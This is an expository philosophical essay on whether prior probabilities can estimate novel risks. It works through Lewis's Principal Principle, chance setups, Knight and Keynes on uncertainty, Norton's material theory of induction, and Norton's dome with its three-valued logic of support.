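# Can prior probabilities estimate risks when no chance setup is known?

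## Chances, degrees of belief and the kinds of ignorance

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before taking the evidence under discussion into account. Anyone who estimates a risk and wants to learn from evidence by the rules of probability needs a prior. Philosophers and engineers disagree about where it may come from when the source of the risk has no track record. One can ask how probable it is that a particular radium atom decays within its half-life, or that a new kind of machine causes a catastrophe in its first ten years of use.

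Physicists use a law to calculate the atom's chance of decaying. The chance that an atom decays within a time t is 1 − exp(−t/τ), where the time constant τ depends on the kind of atom. This chance is exactly one half when t equals the half-life, τ × ln 2. No comparable law covers the machine, but an engineer can still give a number, and people have given such numbers for reactors, the Space Shuttle, particle colliders and advanced AI.

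Bayesians hold that rational degrees of belief obey the probability calculus. Many of them consider such a degree of belief legitimate even if it begins as opinion, because accumulating evidence should eventually outweigh the opinion. The philosopher of science John D. Norton (2010), in *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction*, replies that the calculus applies only where facts about the domain justify it, and that the facts about some physical systems justify no probabilities at all. People on both sides use "probability" for several different things, so the dispute is hard to follow without some distinctions.

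### What "probability" can mean

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), David Lewis distinguishes two of the meanings of probability. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A physical chance is a property of the system itself and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. For example, a tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year even if nobody has heard of tritium. Chances also change with circumstances. Lewis imagines a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turning by tossing a coin. The walker's chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at the start, falls to 26% by 11:30 after bad turnings, and rises to 78% by 11:45 after better luck, whether or not the walker knows these figures.

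Frequency, the share of cases in which an outcome actually occurs, is easy to confuse with chance. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads on every toss, but only about a quarter of ten-toss runs contain exactly five heads. Frequencies are evidence about chances, often the best available, but as Lewis points out, any frequency has some chance of occurring.

Inductive support is how strongly evidence bears on a hypothesis that it does not prove. Norton (2019), in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, treats support as a relation between propositions that is independent of what people think, and he denies that it always behaves like a probability. His example uses the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. The rule works for chances, so an outcome with a chance of 0.01 has a 0.99 chance of not occurring. But if the numbers measure support, and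 the total evidence has no bearing on the claim either way, it seems natural to give both the claim and its negation a number at or near zero. The rule forbids this, because a number near zero for the claim requires a number near one for its negation. Norton concedes that philosophers have argued for decades over how to represent neutral evidence, so the example alone does not settle the argument.

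### Chance setups

A coin has no chance of heads on its own. Lewis remarks that "fair" describes the coin, the tosser, the landing surface, the air and the surroundings together, and he calls the whole a chance setup. The term comes from Ian Hacking's chapter *The chance set-up*, which defines it as a device or part of the world on which someone could conduct trials, each having one result out of a class of possible results. His examples include a piece of radium with a recording mechanism, a stretch of highway and its drivers, and a pair of mice whose offspring may have various genetic make-ups. In the same book, *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), Hacking compares chance to the fragility of a wine glass. A setup can have its chances even if nobody ever runs the trial, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

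Nancy Cartwright (1997), in *Models*, builds on Hacking's broad definition of a chance setup but requires more. For her a chance setup is a kind of "nomological machine", a fixed arrangement of parts that behaves in a regular way so long as nothing interferes. She discusses the philosopher Wesley Salmon's argument that a cause can lower the probability of its effect, since the effect becomes rarer when a weak cause shuts out a strong one. For the probabilities in this example to exist, Cartwright says, there must be a closed container and a mechanism that fixes how often each cause is present and keeps the two apart. The container must hold no other source of the effect, and nothing that destroys the effect as it forms. Her collaborator Towfic Shomar designed such an apparatus, with a source of alpha particles, a proton in a chamber and a magnetic field that goes on and off every fifteen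 minutes. In it, the strong cause produces the effect with a probability of about 0.9 and the weak one with a probability of about 0.1. Cartwright holds that without this arrangement, or another equally specific one, there are no probabilities.

She finds the same dependence in more ordinary cases. One statistics textbook she quotes recommends a standard formula, the Poisson distribution, for telephone calls in a given period but warns against using it for larvae eggs, because eggs tend to cluster. She lists sixteen assumptions that Christopher Pissarides's economic model of unemployment needs to settle whether a worker's probability of finding a job depends on what that probability was one period earlier, and even these do not determine the probability itself.

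Cartwright concludes that it is a mistake to suppose that "just any situation can be described by some probability distribution or other". Her cases support a slightly weaker claim, that scientists get dependable probabilities by building or finding special arrangements. They do not prove that the rest of the world has no probabilities. Her thesis is about chances. The opponent Cartwright (1999) singles out in *Probability machines* believes in probabilities that hold in nature with no machine to generate them. A Bayesian can agree with her against that opponent and still have a credence about a situation that contains no chance setup.

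### From chances to credences

Where somebody does know a chance, there is wide agreement about what to believe. Lewis's Principal Principle tells a reasoner to match credence to known chance. In symbols:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here C is any reasonable initial credence function, A is the outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and E is any further evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible". Evidence is admissible, roughly, if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. Suppose you are certain that a coin has a 50% chance of heads, and you then learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. That record ought to shake your certainty, but if it doesn't, your credence in heads on the next toss should stay at 50%. If a reliable witness who saw that toss reports heads, your credence should go most of the way to 100%, because the report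 bears on the outcome directly.

Norton accepts that belief should match chance for radioactive atoms. He writes that it would be perverse to be nearly certain that an atom will decay within its half-life, because that would be pretending to know more than the physics contains. Wallmann and Williamson (2019), however, argue that the principle is in tension with the claim that conditional degrees of belief are conditional probabilities.

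Lewis also covers the case of an uncertain chance. If someone believes to degree 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, to degree 22% that it is 35%, and to degree 51% that it is 80%, their credence in heads should be the weighted average, 62%. The principle turns beliefs about chances into a belief about the outcome, but it doesn't explain where the 27%, 22% and 51% come from, and these are priors.

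### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem describes how a prior changes when evidence arrives. It follows from the definition of a conditional credence: the credence in H given E is the credence in H and E together, divided by the credence in E. Write this out for a hypothesis H and for a rival K, divide one by the other, and the credence in E cancels:

C(H | E) / C(K | E) = [C(E | H) / C(E | K)] × [C(H) / C(K)]

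The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after the evidence. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under H than under K. The last factor is the prior odds.

A drawer holds ten coins, nine fair and one weighted so that its chance of heads is 80%. Somebody mixes them, draws one and tosses it three times, and it lands heads every time. The prior probability that the coin is weighted is 1/10, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Three heads in a row have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 if the coin is weighted and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it is fair, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 4.1 to 9, or a posterior probability of about 31%.

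If the drawer had held five coins of each sort, the same three tosses would have given a posterior probability of about 80% that the coin was weighted. With one weighted coin in a thousand, the posterior would have been 0.4%. In both cases the prior is itself a physical chance, because mixing the coins and drawing one is a chance setup. If the coin had turned up on a pavement, the finder could do the same arithmetic with any prior, but would have no drawer to base it on. When two hypotheses both entail the evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, which matters for catastrophes that have not happened.

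### Four situations

Physicists know the chances for the radium atom. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) treats the chances for a perfect die as known too, and thinks it "merely ridiculous" to throw one a few hundred thousand times to find the probability of a face. He contrasts the die with hazards that people can measure only by keeping records. A nearly constant share of a champagne producer's bottles burst, so the producer can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like wages. Insurers do much the same with fires. Knight adds that nobody would confidently say that the chance of a particular building burning on a particular day is "really" some definite number. The insurer's figure describes a group of buildings, and a different grouping could produce a different figure.

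We know less about a bent coin than about the die. The coin is a chance setup with a stable chance of heads, but the observer doesn't know that chance and can estimate it by tossing the coin. Suppose the person with Lewis's three hypotheses tosses the coin ten times and gets five heads. By Bayes' theorem, their credence that the chance of heads is 80% falls from 51% to about 12%, and their credence in heads on the next toss falls from 62% to about 49%. Someone who started with different credences in the same three hypotheses would reach nearly the same credences after enough tosses, provided that none of their starting credences was zero.

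Nobody knows whether the new kind of machine is a chance setup. Its design may have a flaw that makes disaster inevitable, or may rule disaster out. It may fail at a steady rate, as radium decays. Or the outcome may depend on decisions that its owners have not yet made and that follow no stable pattern. An observer who doesn't know which of these is true can't know whether repeated trials would converge on any frequency, and the first catastrophe may make further trials impossible.

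In 1921, the economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction between "risk" and "uncertainty". He used "risk" for cases in which people know, from calculation or statistics, how outcomes are distributed in a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Yet he also says the distinction makes no difference to how a person facing a single case acts, since that person expresses the value of an opinion as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and treats it like any other probability.

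In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of nearly the same name, Keynes (1937) excludes roulette from what he means by uncertainty. He calls life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. His examples of what he does mean are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years on and the obsolescence of a new invention. He finds no scientific basis for any calculable probability in these cases: "We simply do not know." He adds that people still have to act, and that they behave as if they had a proper calculation behind them. The outbreak of war in 1939 does not show what probability, if any, a careful person should have given it two years earlier. Keynes and Knight are both describing what people can know or calculate, and neither's remarks settle whether there was a chance to be known.

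In Norton's examples, the full physics is known and contains no chances. One is a point mass at rest on top of a specially shaped dome, which under Newton's laws may stay there forever or slide off at any moment. Another is an infinite chain of masses and springs that may or may not start moving by itself. The equations allow each of these futures but assign them no probabilities. Collecting records would not help, because by stipulation there is nothing left to find out.

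Most novel risks are not like the dome. Norton can show that anyone who puts a number on the dome is claiming more than the physics contains, because all the physics is there to inspect. But someone who puts a number on the machine may be guessing at a chance that exists and that better engineering knowledge would uncover. So even a conclusive case against probabilities on the dome would not apply to the machine without a further argument that a person who does not know whether there are chances is no more entitled to a number than a person who knows there are none. A Bayesian cannot simply cite the bent coin in reply. Ten tosses were informative there because the coin had a stable chance of heads, and nobody knows whether the machine has a stable chance of anything.

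## The material theory of induction

Norton's general theory of inductive inference gives him a reason to object when someone who doesn't know whether a machine has any chances guesses at a probability. Norton holds that an inductive inference is good only where some fact about its subject makes it good. These facts are contingent, and each holds only in a limited domain, which may be large or small. He concludes that no inductive rule or calculus, including the probability calculus, is valid in every domain, a view he summarizes as "all induction is local."

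Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) contrasts induction with deduction. Anyone can infer "Some electrons have spin half" from "All electrons have spin half" without knowing what electrons or spin are, because the inference depends only on the words "all" and "some". Philosophers have long looked for inductive rules that likewise separate good inferences from bad ones by their form. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) calls accounts based on such rules formal theories, and he includes Bayesianism among them because it offers one template, Bayes' theorem, for degrees of belief on any subject.

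### Bismuth and the weather in Pittsburgh

Norton's simplest argument compares two inferences with the same form, from one case to all cases. The first is that a sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. The second is that the temperature in Pittsburgh was 8°C at noon on the first day of the new millennium, so it will be 8°C there at noon on the first day of every new millennium. Only the inference about bismuth is good. Chemical elements are generally uniform in their physical properties, and this fact warrants that inference, while no such fact holds for the weather.

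The word "generally" is needed because a few elements, such as sulphur, have several forms with different melting points. In 2003 Norton compared bismuth with wax. If some samples of wax melt at 91°C, it would be rash to infer that all wax does, since "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

A defender of formal rules could restrict the rule, for example to things of a uniform kind. Norton replies that the defender can explain "uniform" only by citing particular facts about bismuth or wax, or by saying that uniform kinds are those for which the rule works, which is circular. He makes the same complaint about John Stuart Mill's principle that the course of nature is uniform. Nature varies in most respects, and the principle does not specify the respects in which it is uniform.

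Norton also gives a more general argument with two premises. The first is that anyone who uses an inductive rule presupposes a fact about the world. An inductive conclusion claims more than the evidence for it, so any such rule would lead people astray in some possible worlds, and its users must presuppose that the actual world is not one of these. The second premise is that no single fact of this kind holds in every domain. Norton supports it by arguing that the candidates proposed so far have failed. But this is itself an induction, from the candidates he has examined to all the others, and someone may yet propose a better one.

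### Curie's inference about radium

The opening chapter of Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* examines an inference by Marie Curie. She needed several tons of uranium ore residue and several thousand crystallisations to obtain a few decigrams of radium. From this small sample, she reported in her 1903 doctoral thesis that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride. Ten years later, Ernest Rutherford stated the result for radium salts in general. Neither seems to have doubted the step from a few crystals to all crystals.

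Their confidence can't have come from the form "some, therefore all", because the same form would support the conclusion that all such crystals are prepared by Curie in Paris. Even generalising the crystals' exact shape would have been a bad choice, since table salt usually forms cubes but can form octahedra in the presence of urea. Chemists can generalise the crystal system, a classification by the lengths of a crystal's axes and the angles between them, which had taken crystallographers about a century to find.

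René Just Haüy, who began this work in the late eighteenth century, thought that each crystalline substance consists of tiny identical blocks and so has one characteristic form. If he had been right, the form of all crystals of a substance could have been deduced from a single one. But some substances are polymorphic, meaning that they have several forms, as carbon does in graphite and diamond. Norton takes Curie's warranting fact to be the weaker principle that, generally, each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. Her inference was inductive because polymorphism could have made its conclusion false.

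Curie lowered even that risk by stating her result as a comparison with barium chloride. Radium and barium are so similar chemically that if radium chloride had a second form, barium chloride would probably have one too, and the comparison would still hold. In *Author's responses*, Norton (2020) responded to criticism from Pat Corvini by restricting the generalisation to samples prepared under comparable conditions, while keeping the same warranting fact, because temperature, impurities or the rate of evaporation might affect the crystals.

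A Bayesian can analyse the inference too. Let H be the hypothesis that all samples belong to a certain crystal system, and let q be the probability that any one sample would appear to belong to it if H were false. Suppose that n samples all appear to belong to it, and that they are independent of one another if H is false. Then

C(H | E) / C(not-H | E) = (1/qⁿ) × C(H) / C(not-H)

Enough samples would outweigh any prior above zero, but Curie had only a few. With three samples, the posterior is 99.9% if the prior is 50% and q = 0.1, but 47% if the prior is 10% and q = 0.5. Norton asks where anyone would find the right values for the prior and q.

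A Bayesian could answer that what chemists knew in 1903 favours the higher figure. Norton agrees that a Bayesian could use the weakened principle to derive a high probability for Curie's conclusion, but he thinks this restates what chemists had already established and adds an illusion of precision. The example supports him to the extent that Curie managed without a number, but it does not show that a number would have misled her.

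### Where the probability calculus applies

Norton holds that probability is the right logic for some domains, where familiar facts warrant its use. His examples include the probabilistic laws of quantum mechanics, statistical mechanics and population genetics. Random sampling also warrants it, as when forensic scientists identify suspects by their DNA. Randomly assigning patients to a treatment or control group does too, and lets researchers calculate how probable a given difference between the groups would be if the treatment had no effect. In a clinical trial, researchers build the chance setup themselves, much as Cartwright would expect.

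Bayesians give prior probabilities to the big bang theory and its old rival, the steady state theory, on the same scale they use for a coin toss. Norton points out that the coin's physical properties justify the probability assigned to it. No random process supplies chances for the two cosmologies.

A warranting fact makes an inference good whether or not anybody knows the fact. In a note from March 2020, Norton distinguishes which inductive inferences are good from how people can know that they are. If the new machine fails at a steady rate, that fact warrants a probability of failure. If it doesn't, there may be no fact that warrants one. Norton would therefore object that an engineer who estimates the probability cannot tell whether the evidence supports any number until somebody finds out what kind of system the machine is. He need not call the estimate false. A Bayesian may answer that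 the estimate expresses only the engineer's own uncertainty. Norton considers this a change of subject, from what the evidence supports to what somebody thinks.

### How learning facts reduces inductive risk

Any inductive conclusion may be false, a danger Norton calls inductive risk. People who rely on a general rule can assess this risk only by asking how reliable the rule is, and the question of how often generalisations from samples succeed has no useful answer. Chemists can, however, find out how often salts of a certain type have more than one crystal form. Norton describes this as moving the risk from the rule to a fact, where research can reduce it. A newly learned fact also warrants further inferences, so scientists become better at induction by learning more about their subject.

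In the case of Galileo's law of fall, one additional fact settles almost everything. Suppose that the distances a body falls in successive units of time are in the ratios 1, 3, 5, 7. The series might continue with 9, 11, 13 if it consists of the odd numbers, with 11, 13, 17 if it consists of 1 and the odd primes, or with 2, 7, 7 if it consists of the decimal digits of 359/2645. All these hypotheses entail the evidence, so the evidence doesn't change the odds between them.

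Galileo also held that the ratios are the same whatever unit of time one chooses. If the unit doubles, the distances combine in pairs. The odd numbers then give 4, 12, 20, which are again in the ratios 1, 3, 5. The primes give 4, 12, 24, or 1, 3, 6, so they fail the test. Norton states that the only laws that pass it for every unit of time are those in which the distance d(t) fallen in the t-th unit is proportional to

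tᵖ − (t − 1)ᵖ

for some number p greater than zero. One measurement then determines p. If the body falls three times as far in the second unit as in the first, 2ᵖ − 1 = 3, so p = 2 and the distances follow the odd numbers indefinitely. A Bayesian who knew this could give a prior of zero to every law that fails the test, but would be relying on the same fact.

Learning more can also reveal that an inference was never a good one. If the climate of a place is stable, a long run of snowy winters warrants predicting that the next one will be snowy, and the prediction was reasonable even if no snow falls. If the climate is warming, the same record may not warrant the prediction. A machine's accident-free record raises the similar question of whether the conditions under which people ran it safely will continue.

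### The regress objection

Chemists learned the weakened form of Haüy's principle by induction. If Norton is right, that induction needed a warranting fact, which somebody must also have learned by induction, and so on. Formal theories face a similar difficulty, known as the problem of induction. Defending an inductive rule by its past successes uses the rule to justify itself, and defending it by another rule raises the question of what justifies that one. In 2003 Norton claimed that his theory escapes the problem because scientists ordinarily trace facts back to other facts. He suggested that the chain might end in "brute facts of experience".

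In 2010 the philosophers John Worrall and Tom Kelly argued that this doesn't work. Worrall pointed out that brute facts presumably concern single cases, but the chain must include general claims at some stage, so the first generalisation still has to be justified. Kelly imagined someone just before they acquire their first piece of inductive knowledge. They know only what they have observed and what follows from it by deduction, and none of this seems able to justify a conclusion that goes beyond it.

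Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, admits that his earlier answer was underdeveloped. He now answers that scientists can assume the warranting fact they need as a hypothesis, use it to draw inferences, and take on an obligation to find support for it later. If they find none, they must give up the inferences. Norton adds that Kelly treats a claim about what supports what as a claim about what a person must know beforehand.

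Norton argues that as a science matures, its results come to support one another in many directions, and general claims don't always rest on more general ones. His example is the conservation of energy. In a lecture in Karlsruhe in the winter of 1862–63, Hermann Helmholtz went through falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and electrical machines, and concluded that whenever one force of nature loses its capacity for work, another kind of activity takes its place. Einstein's equation E = mc² later connected energy with mass, so the chemists' evidence for the conservation of mass became evidence for the conservation of energy too. This network contains circles of support, but Norton thinks they are harmless unless a critic can show that they lead to a contradiction or leave the facts undetermined.

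Norton's reply is more convincing for energy, which has many independent lines of evidence, than for a subject about which people know little. He says that justification may be only partial in a young science. An engineer could provisionally assume that a new machine fails at a constant rate and calculate probabilities from that. But the engineer would then need evidence for the assumption, and if the first failure would be a catastrophe, it may not be possible to run the necessary tests.

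If Worrall and Kelly are right, Norton cannot explain how anyone comes to know a warranting fact. That would be a serious fault in his theory, but it would not refute his claim about probabilities. Bayesians also have to justify their calculus, and Norton thinks their proofs that evidential support must be probabilistic are circular.

### How strongly a fact warrants an inference

Decisions about risk often depend on matters of degree. Suppose engineers find strong evidence that a reactor is safe and strong evidence that a dam is safe. A government with money to improve only one would like to know which evidence is stronger. On Norton's theory, there may be no answer. Norton writes that "strong" means one thing in crystallography and another in astronomy, and that in general there is no precise way to compare the two. Even within one field, there is usually no precise difference between "strong"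 and "very strong". Curie's inference is strong to the extent that chemists can discount polymorphism, and Norton offers no further measure of its strength.

He does not regard this as a gap in the theory, because he thinks inductive support itself is this imprecise. Strengths of support are easy to compare when the facts are probabilistic. The chance of at least one head in ten tosses of a fair coin is about 0.999. If a parent has a 0.99 chance of passing on a genetic trait, the difference between the two chances will eventually appear in the frequencies. A figure of 0.99 for a conclusion in crystallography would have no such connection to frequencies.

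Norton accepts rankings of plausibility without numbers. He discusses Bertrand Russell's observation that people who already think it likely that we survive death will take a psychic's messages as evidence of survival, while others will look for another explanation. Each side only has to judge one explanation more plausible than another. Norton suspects that Bayesians who decline to give exact figures in such cases are really using a weaker logic that permits only rankings.

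But a ranking is not always enough. People commonly decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost by multiplying the probability of an accident by the loss it would cause, and they cannot multiply "less plausible than the alternative" by a loss. This gives the objection to Norton's claim about probabilities some force, because if rational decisions require numbers, people have a practical reason to assign them even where no fact about the system warrants any. Norton could still let the government use a number to make its decision while denying that the evidence supports that number.

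### Whether a universal rule returns

One might also accept that facts matter but object that a general rule lies behind them. Curie's inference, for instance, might be a case of "Generally, X; therefore, X in this case". Norton replies that "generally" refers to different risks in different subjects. An astronomer may infer that a new asteroid goes round the sun in the same direction as the earth, because most objects in the solar system do. The risk is that the asteroid formed in an unusual way, which has nothing to do with polymorphism, the risk in Curie's inference. One might also combine all the warranting facts into a single fact that holds everywhere. Norton answers that anyone using it would have to pick out the part about crystals, or asteroids, and ignore the rest.

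Alan Baker suggests keeping the simple rules as defaults and following them until there is a reason not to. Norton objects that a default should be right most of the time. A sensible default is that lightning strikes the tallest object. But the rule "all observed Fs have been G, so the next F will be G" gives a false result for almost any substitution for F and G, and seems reliable only because people choose examples such as green emeralds. Kevin Davey accepts that induction depends on context but proposes one universal rule, inference to the best explanation. Norton says he looked for a distinctive notion of explanation in the standard scientific examples of this inference and found none.

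If Baker or Davey is right, not all induction is local in Norton's sense. But a default rule or a preference for the best explanation does not by itself require anyone to assign a probability, so Norton's claim about probabilities could still be true. It could not be true if the universal rule were the probability calculus. A Bayesian can agree that facts about elements and weather make the inference about bismuth good and the one about Pittsburgh bad, and say that these facts affect the priors and likelihoods but not the calculus. Norton came close to this description in 2003, when he wrote that Bayesianism is a rather weak system, which yields a "mini-inductive logic" for a domain once someone has specified the probabilities there.

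The examples of bismuth and radium cannot refute this Bayesian, who agrees with Norton about which inferences are good and differs only in expressing their strength as a probability. To refute this view, Norton needs a case in which the facts are complete and assigning any probability would add a claim that goes beyond them. He believes the mass on the dome is such a case, and he proposes a logic for it with only three values: necessary, possible and impossible.

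## The dome and other systems with possibilities but no chances

The mass on Norton's dome slides without friction and is at rest exactly on the apex at time t = 0. Because of the dome's shape, Newton's laws allow the mass to start sliding at any later moment, in any direction, without being disturbed.

### A mass that can move without a push

Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, specifies the shape of the surface with a formula. At a distance r from the apex, measured along the surface, the surface has dropped by

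h = (2/3g) r^(3/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The force that pulls a unit mass along the surface is g times the slope dh/dr. Differentiating h gives a slope of √r/g, so the force is √r, and Newton's second law becomes

r″ = √r

where r″ is the acceleration. One solution is r = 0 at all times. There is no force at the apex, so the mass stays there. But for any time T there is another solution, in which the mass rests until T and then moves according to

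r = (t − T)⁴/144

We can check this by differentiating twice. After T, the speed is (t − T)³/36 and the acceleration is (t − T)²/12, which equals the square root of (t − T)⁴/144, so the equation holds. It also holds before T because r and r″ are both zero. The two parts join smoothly, since position, speed and acceleration are all zero at T.

Newton's equations usually have only one solution for a given starting position and speed. Mathematicians can prove this when the force changes at a limited rate from place to place (the Lipschitz condition). The slope of √r is 1/(2√r), which grows without limit near the apex, so the proof doesn't apply to the dome. Norton started from a textbook equation that breaks the condition and worked backwards to find a surface that produces it. Vanpoucke and Wenmackers (2021), in *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems*, trace the problem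 to the nineteenth century, when Poisson looked for mechanical versions of such equations and Boussinesq considered masses at rest on hills.

Norton argues that nothing needs to set the mass off at T, because Newton's laws do not require a first cause and there would be no moment for it to act. T is the last moment of rest, and there is no first moment of motion. The acceleration at T is still zero, as the first law requires when there is no net force.

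### Springs, dominoes and an infinite lottery

Norton's infinite chain of masses and springs starts at rest, with the springs unstretched. If it begins to move, the first mass moves because the second moves, the second because the third does, and so on without end. A finite chain, however long, would stay still, because nothing could set off its last mass. Norton compares this to an infinite row of dominoes in which the falls take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on. The whole row can collapse in one second although no domino was the first to fall. He considers such behaviour normal for Newtonian systems with infinitely many parts, but the dome an exception. Small changes to the dome remove the indeterminism.

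A system can have possibilities but no chances without involving waiting times. In Newtonian gravity, infinitely many gravitational fields fit matter spread evenly through infinite space, and the theory contains no probabilities for them. One can calculate the force on a test body by dividing the matter into parallel slabs and adding up their pulls, but the result depends on which way the slabs run and where one starts adding.

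The infinite lottery is a machine that picks one of the numbers 1, 2, 3, … without favouring any. The numbers can't have equal probabilities that add up to 1. If each has the same probability above zero, the sum is infinite, and if each has probability zero, the sum is zero. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed dropping the rule for adding infinitely many probabilities, so that each number can have probability zero while the whole set has probability 1.

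Norton argues that this does not go far enough. If the machine favours no number, the chances should stay the same when someone rearranges the labels on the outcomes. The numbers can be divided into four sets, each containing every fourth number: 1, 5, 9, …; 2, 6, 10, …; and so on. Any two of these sets can exchange labels, so all four should have the same chance, a quarter. But the set 1, 5, 9, … can also exchange labels with all the remaining numbers together, since both are infinite, so its chance should be a half. No probabilities can satisfy both requirements, even if only finitely many of them are ever added together.

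The physicist Edwin Jaynes, a leading Bayesian, blamed such puzzles on jumping to an infinite set without specifying how finite sets approach it. If the numbers come in a fixed order, one can count how many of the first thousand, or the first million, belong to a given set. Norton replies that the fixed order turns the machine into a different one, with a preferred numbering. Jaynes's restriction does not affect engineers, since any lottery people can build has finitely many tickets, but it does limit the claim that the probability calculus applies to every well-defined problem.

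### Why the law of radioactive decay does not fit

Let E be the evidence that the mass on the dome is at rest at t = 0, together with all the physics. Let H(T₁, T₂) be the hypothesis that it starts to move at or after T₁ and before T₂. Norton asks how strongly E supports H(T₁, T₂).

The mass could be treated like a radioactive atom. An atom that has survived for a hundred years is as likely to decay in the next minute as a new one, and the exponential law, 1 − exp(−t/τ), is the only decay law with this property. The dome seems to share this property, because the mass is in the same state however long it has been at rest. So if any probability law fits the dome, it should be the exponential law.

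But the answer depends on the law's time constant, τ. The probability that the mass moves by t = 1 is 0.99995 if τ is 0.1, 0.63 if τ is 1, and 0.095 if τ is 10. Physicists can measure τ for a radioactive element, but nothing in the physics of the dome corresponds to it, so anyone who chooses a value is adding a fact about how soon the mass tends to move.

The equation of motion does not single out any waiting time. If r(t) is a solution of r″ = √r, then so is λ⁴ r(t/λ) for any positive number λ, and a mass that leaves at time T in the first solution leaves at λT in the second. Stretching the time scale therefore turns each possible motion into another possible motion. A time can be calculated from the size of a particular dome, but no law connects that time with how long the mass waits. *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) uses the equation r″ = c√r, where c is a constant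 with units, and √g/c is a time. But g and c describe the shape of the dome and how fast the mass slides once it has started.

A uniform distribution has no time constant. It gives the same small probability ε to every unit of time, from now to infinity. Statisticians call such a distribution improper because its total is infinite rather than 1, but they sometimes use one anyway. Norton objects that it also adds facts, since it makes motion starting between t = 2 and t = 4 exactly twice as probable as motion starting between t = 1 and t = 2, and nothing in the physics supports that ratio.

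De Finetti's rule allows the mass to have probability zero of starting in any finite period and still have probability 1 of starting at some time. It is then practically certain that the mass will wait longer than any given finite period. This is a definite prediction, but Norton points out that treating 1/T, the inverse of the waiting time, in the same way leads to the opposite prediction.

### Three values instead of a probability

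The physics of the dome only settles which motions can happen. Norton therefore allows the support that B gives to A, written [A | B], just three values:

- [A | B] = necessary, if B entails A
- [A | B] = impossible, if B entails that A is false
- [A | B] = possible, in all other cases

If the mass starts to move between t = 10 and t = 20, it is necessary that it starts between 0 and 100, and impossible that it starts between 20 and 30. If all we know is E, we can say only that H(0, 10), H(10, 20) and H(0, 20) are all possible.

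This logic is not additive. If H(0, 10) and H(10, 20) had the same probability p, then H(0, 20) would have probability 2p, because it is true whenever either of the other two is true, and they cannot both be true. Under Norton's rules, all three hypotheses have the same value.

Norton's logic may be weaker than it needs to be, because it gives both "the mass moves within a second" and "the mass moves within a century" the value "possible" and does not rank them. The first entails the second, so a prize for the mass moving within a century is at least as good as the same prize for it moving within a second, and in some futures it is better. One could add a ranking based on entailment without adding any physics. The result would still be far from a probability, since it would not compare H(0, 10) with H(10, 20), so this criticism does little to help the Bayesian.

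### Two Bayesian replies

Norton considers two ways a Bayesian might resist. One is to reproduce the three values with an ordinary probability function. The Bayesian takes any function that gives 1 to whatever the evidence entails, 0 to whatever it rules out, and a value in between to every other hypothesis about an interval of time, then translates 1 as "necessary", 0 as "impossible" and everything else as "possible". The exponential law would work, provided some probability is left for the mass never moving.

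Norton answers that the Bayesian is then using probabilities as a computing device. Probabilities are useful as a measure of support because they add, and the translation discards this property. He points out that one could also simulate probabilities with numbers that multiply where probabilities add, and nobody would conclude that those numbers are the true logic of induction. This seems right, but the Bayesian's construction does show that a person can have a probability for every interval without contradicting the three-valued logic. The remaining question is whether the extra detail in their numbers does any harm.

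The other reply is that the probabilities only express a person's opinion. Norton complains that this changes the subject. He also argues that the approach fails by its own standard for the dome, because subjective Bayesians expect evidence to outweigh opinion eventually, and evidence from the dome never does.

Suppose someone is undecided between the exponential law with time constant 0.1 and the same law with time constant 10, and gives each a credence of 50%. They watch the mass stay at rest for one unit of time. By Bayes' theorem, their credence in the longer time constant rises to 99.995%, and their credence that the mass will move in the next unit of time falls from 55% to about 10%. But the dome has no time constant, so they have not learned that it is a slow dome. Observation does settle some hypotheses about the dome, but only by deduction. For example, if the mass is still at rest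 at t = 1, it did not start moving before then.

Norton's argument works against anyone who uses subjective probabilities to measure what the evidence supports. It doesn't show that the person in the example is inconsistent, and a Bayesian who only wants each person's opinions to be consistent can accept everything Norton says about the dome. His argument also depends on knowing all the physics, which nobody does for a new kind of machine.

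### Whether the dome is a Newtonian system

Some critics deny that the dome belongs to Newtonian mechanics. They may say the theory was always meant to be deterministic, so Newton's three laws need a fourth to exclude the dome. Norton answers that it is hard to find a suitable law. A law that only demanded determinism would not determine whether the mass stays or leaves. Alexandre Korolev has suggested that the Lipschitz condition is a tacit assumption of Newtonian physics, but requiring it may exclude too much. If the mass starts at the apex with some speed, the equation r″ = √r has exactly one solution even though the condition still fails.

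The philosopher David Malament found that a mass passing over the apex at any speed above zero flies off the surface, because the surface curves away infinitely sharply there and gravity cannot pull the mass down fast enough to follow it. Norton accepts this, but a mass that starts from rest stays on the surface, and its motion remains undetermined. *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena. A Critical Study of Physical Interpretations* (2020) quotes a passage in which Malament doubts that it does justice to the case to say simply that Newtonian mechanics is indeterministic or that the dome is not a proper Newtonian system. Samuel Fletcher, a philosopher of physics, argues that there are several useful conceptions of classical mechanics, that none of them is the correct one, and that determinism holds in some and fails in others. Mark Wilson attributes many such puzzles to gaps in classical physics,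 where the theory needs further assumptions that it does not supply.

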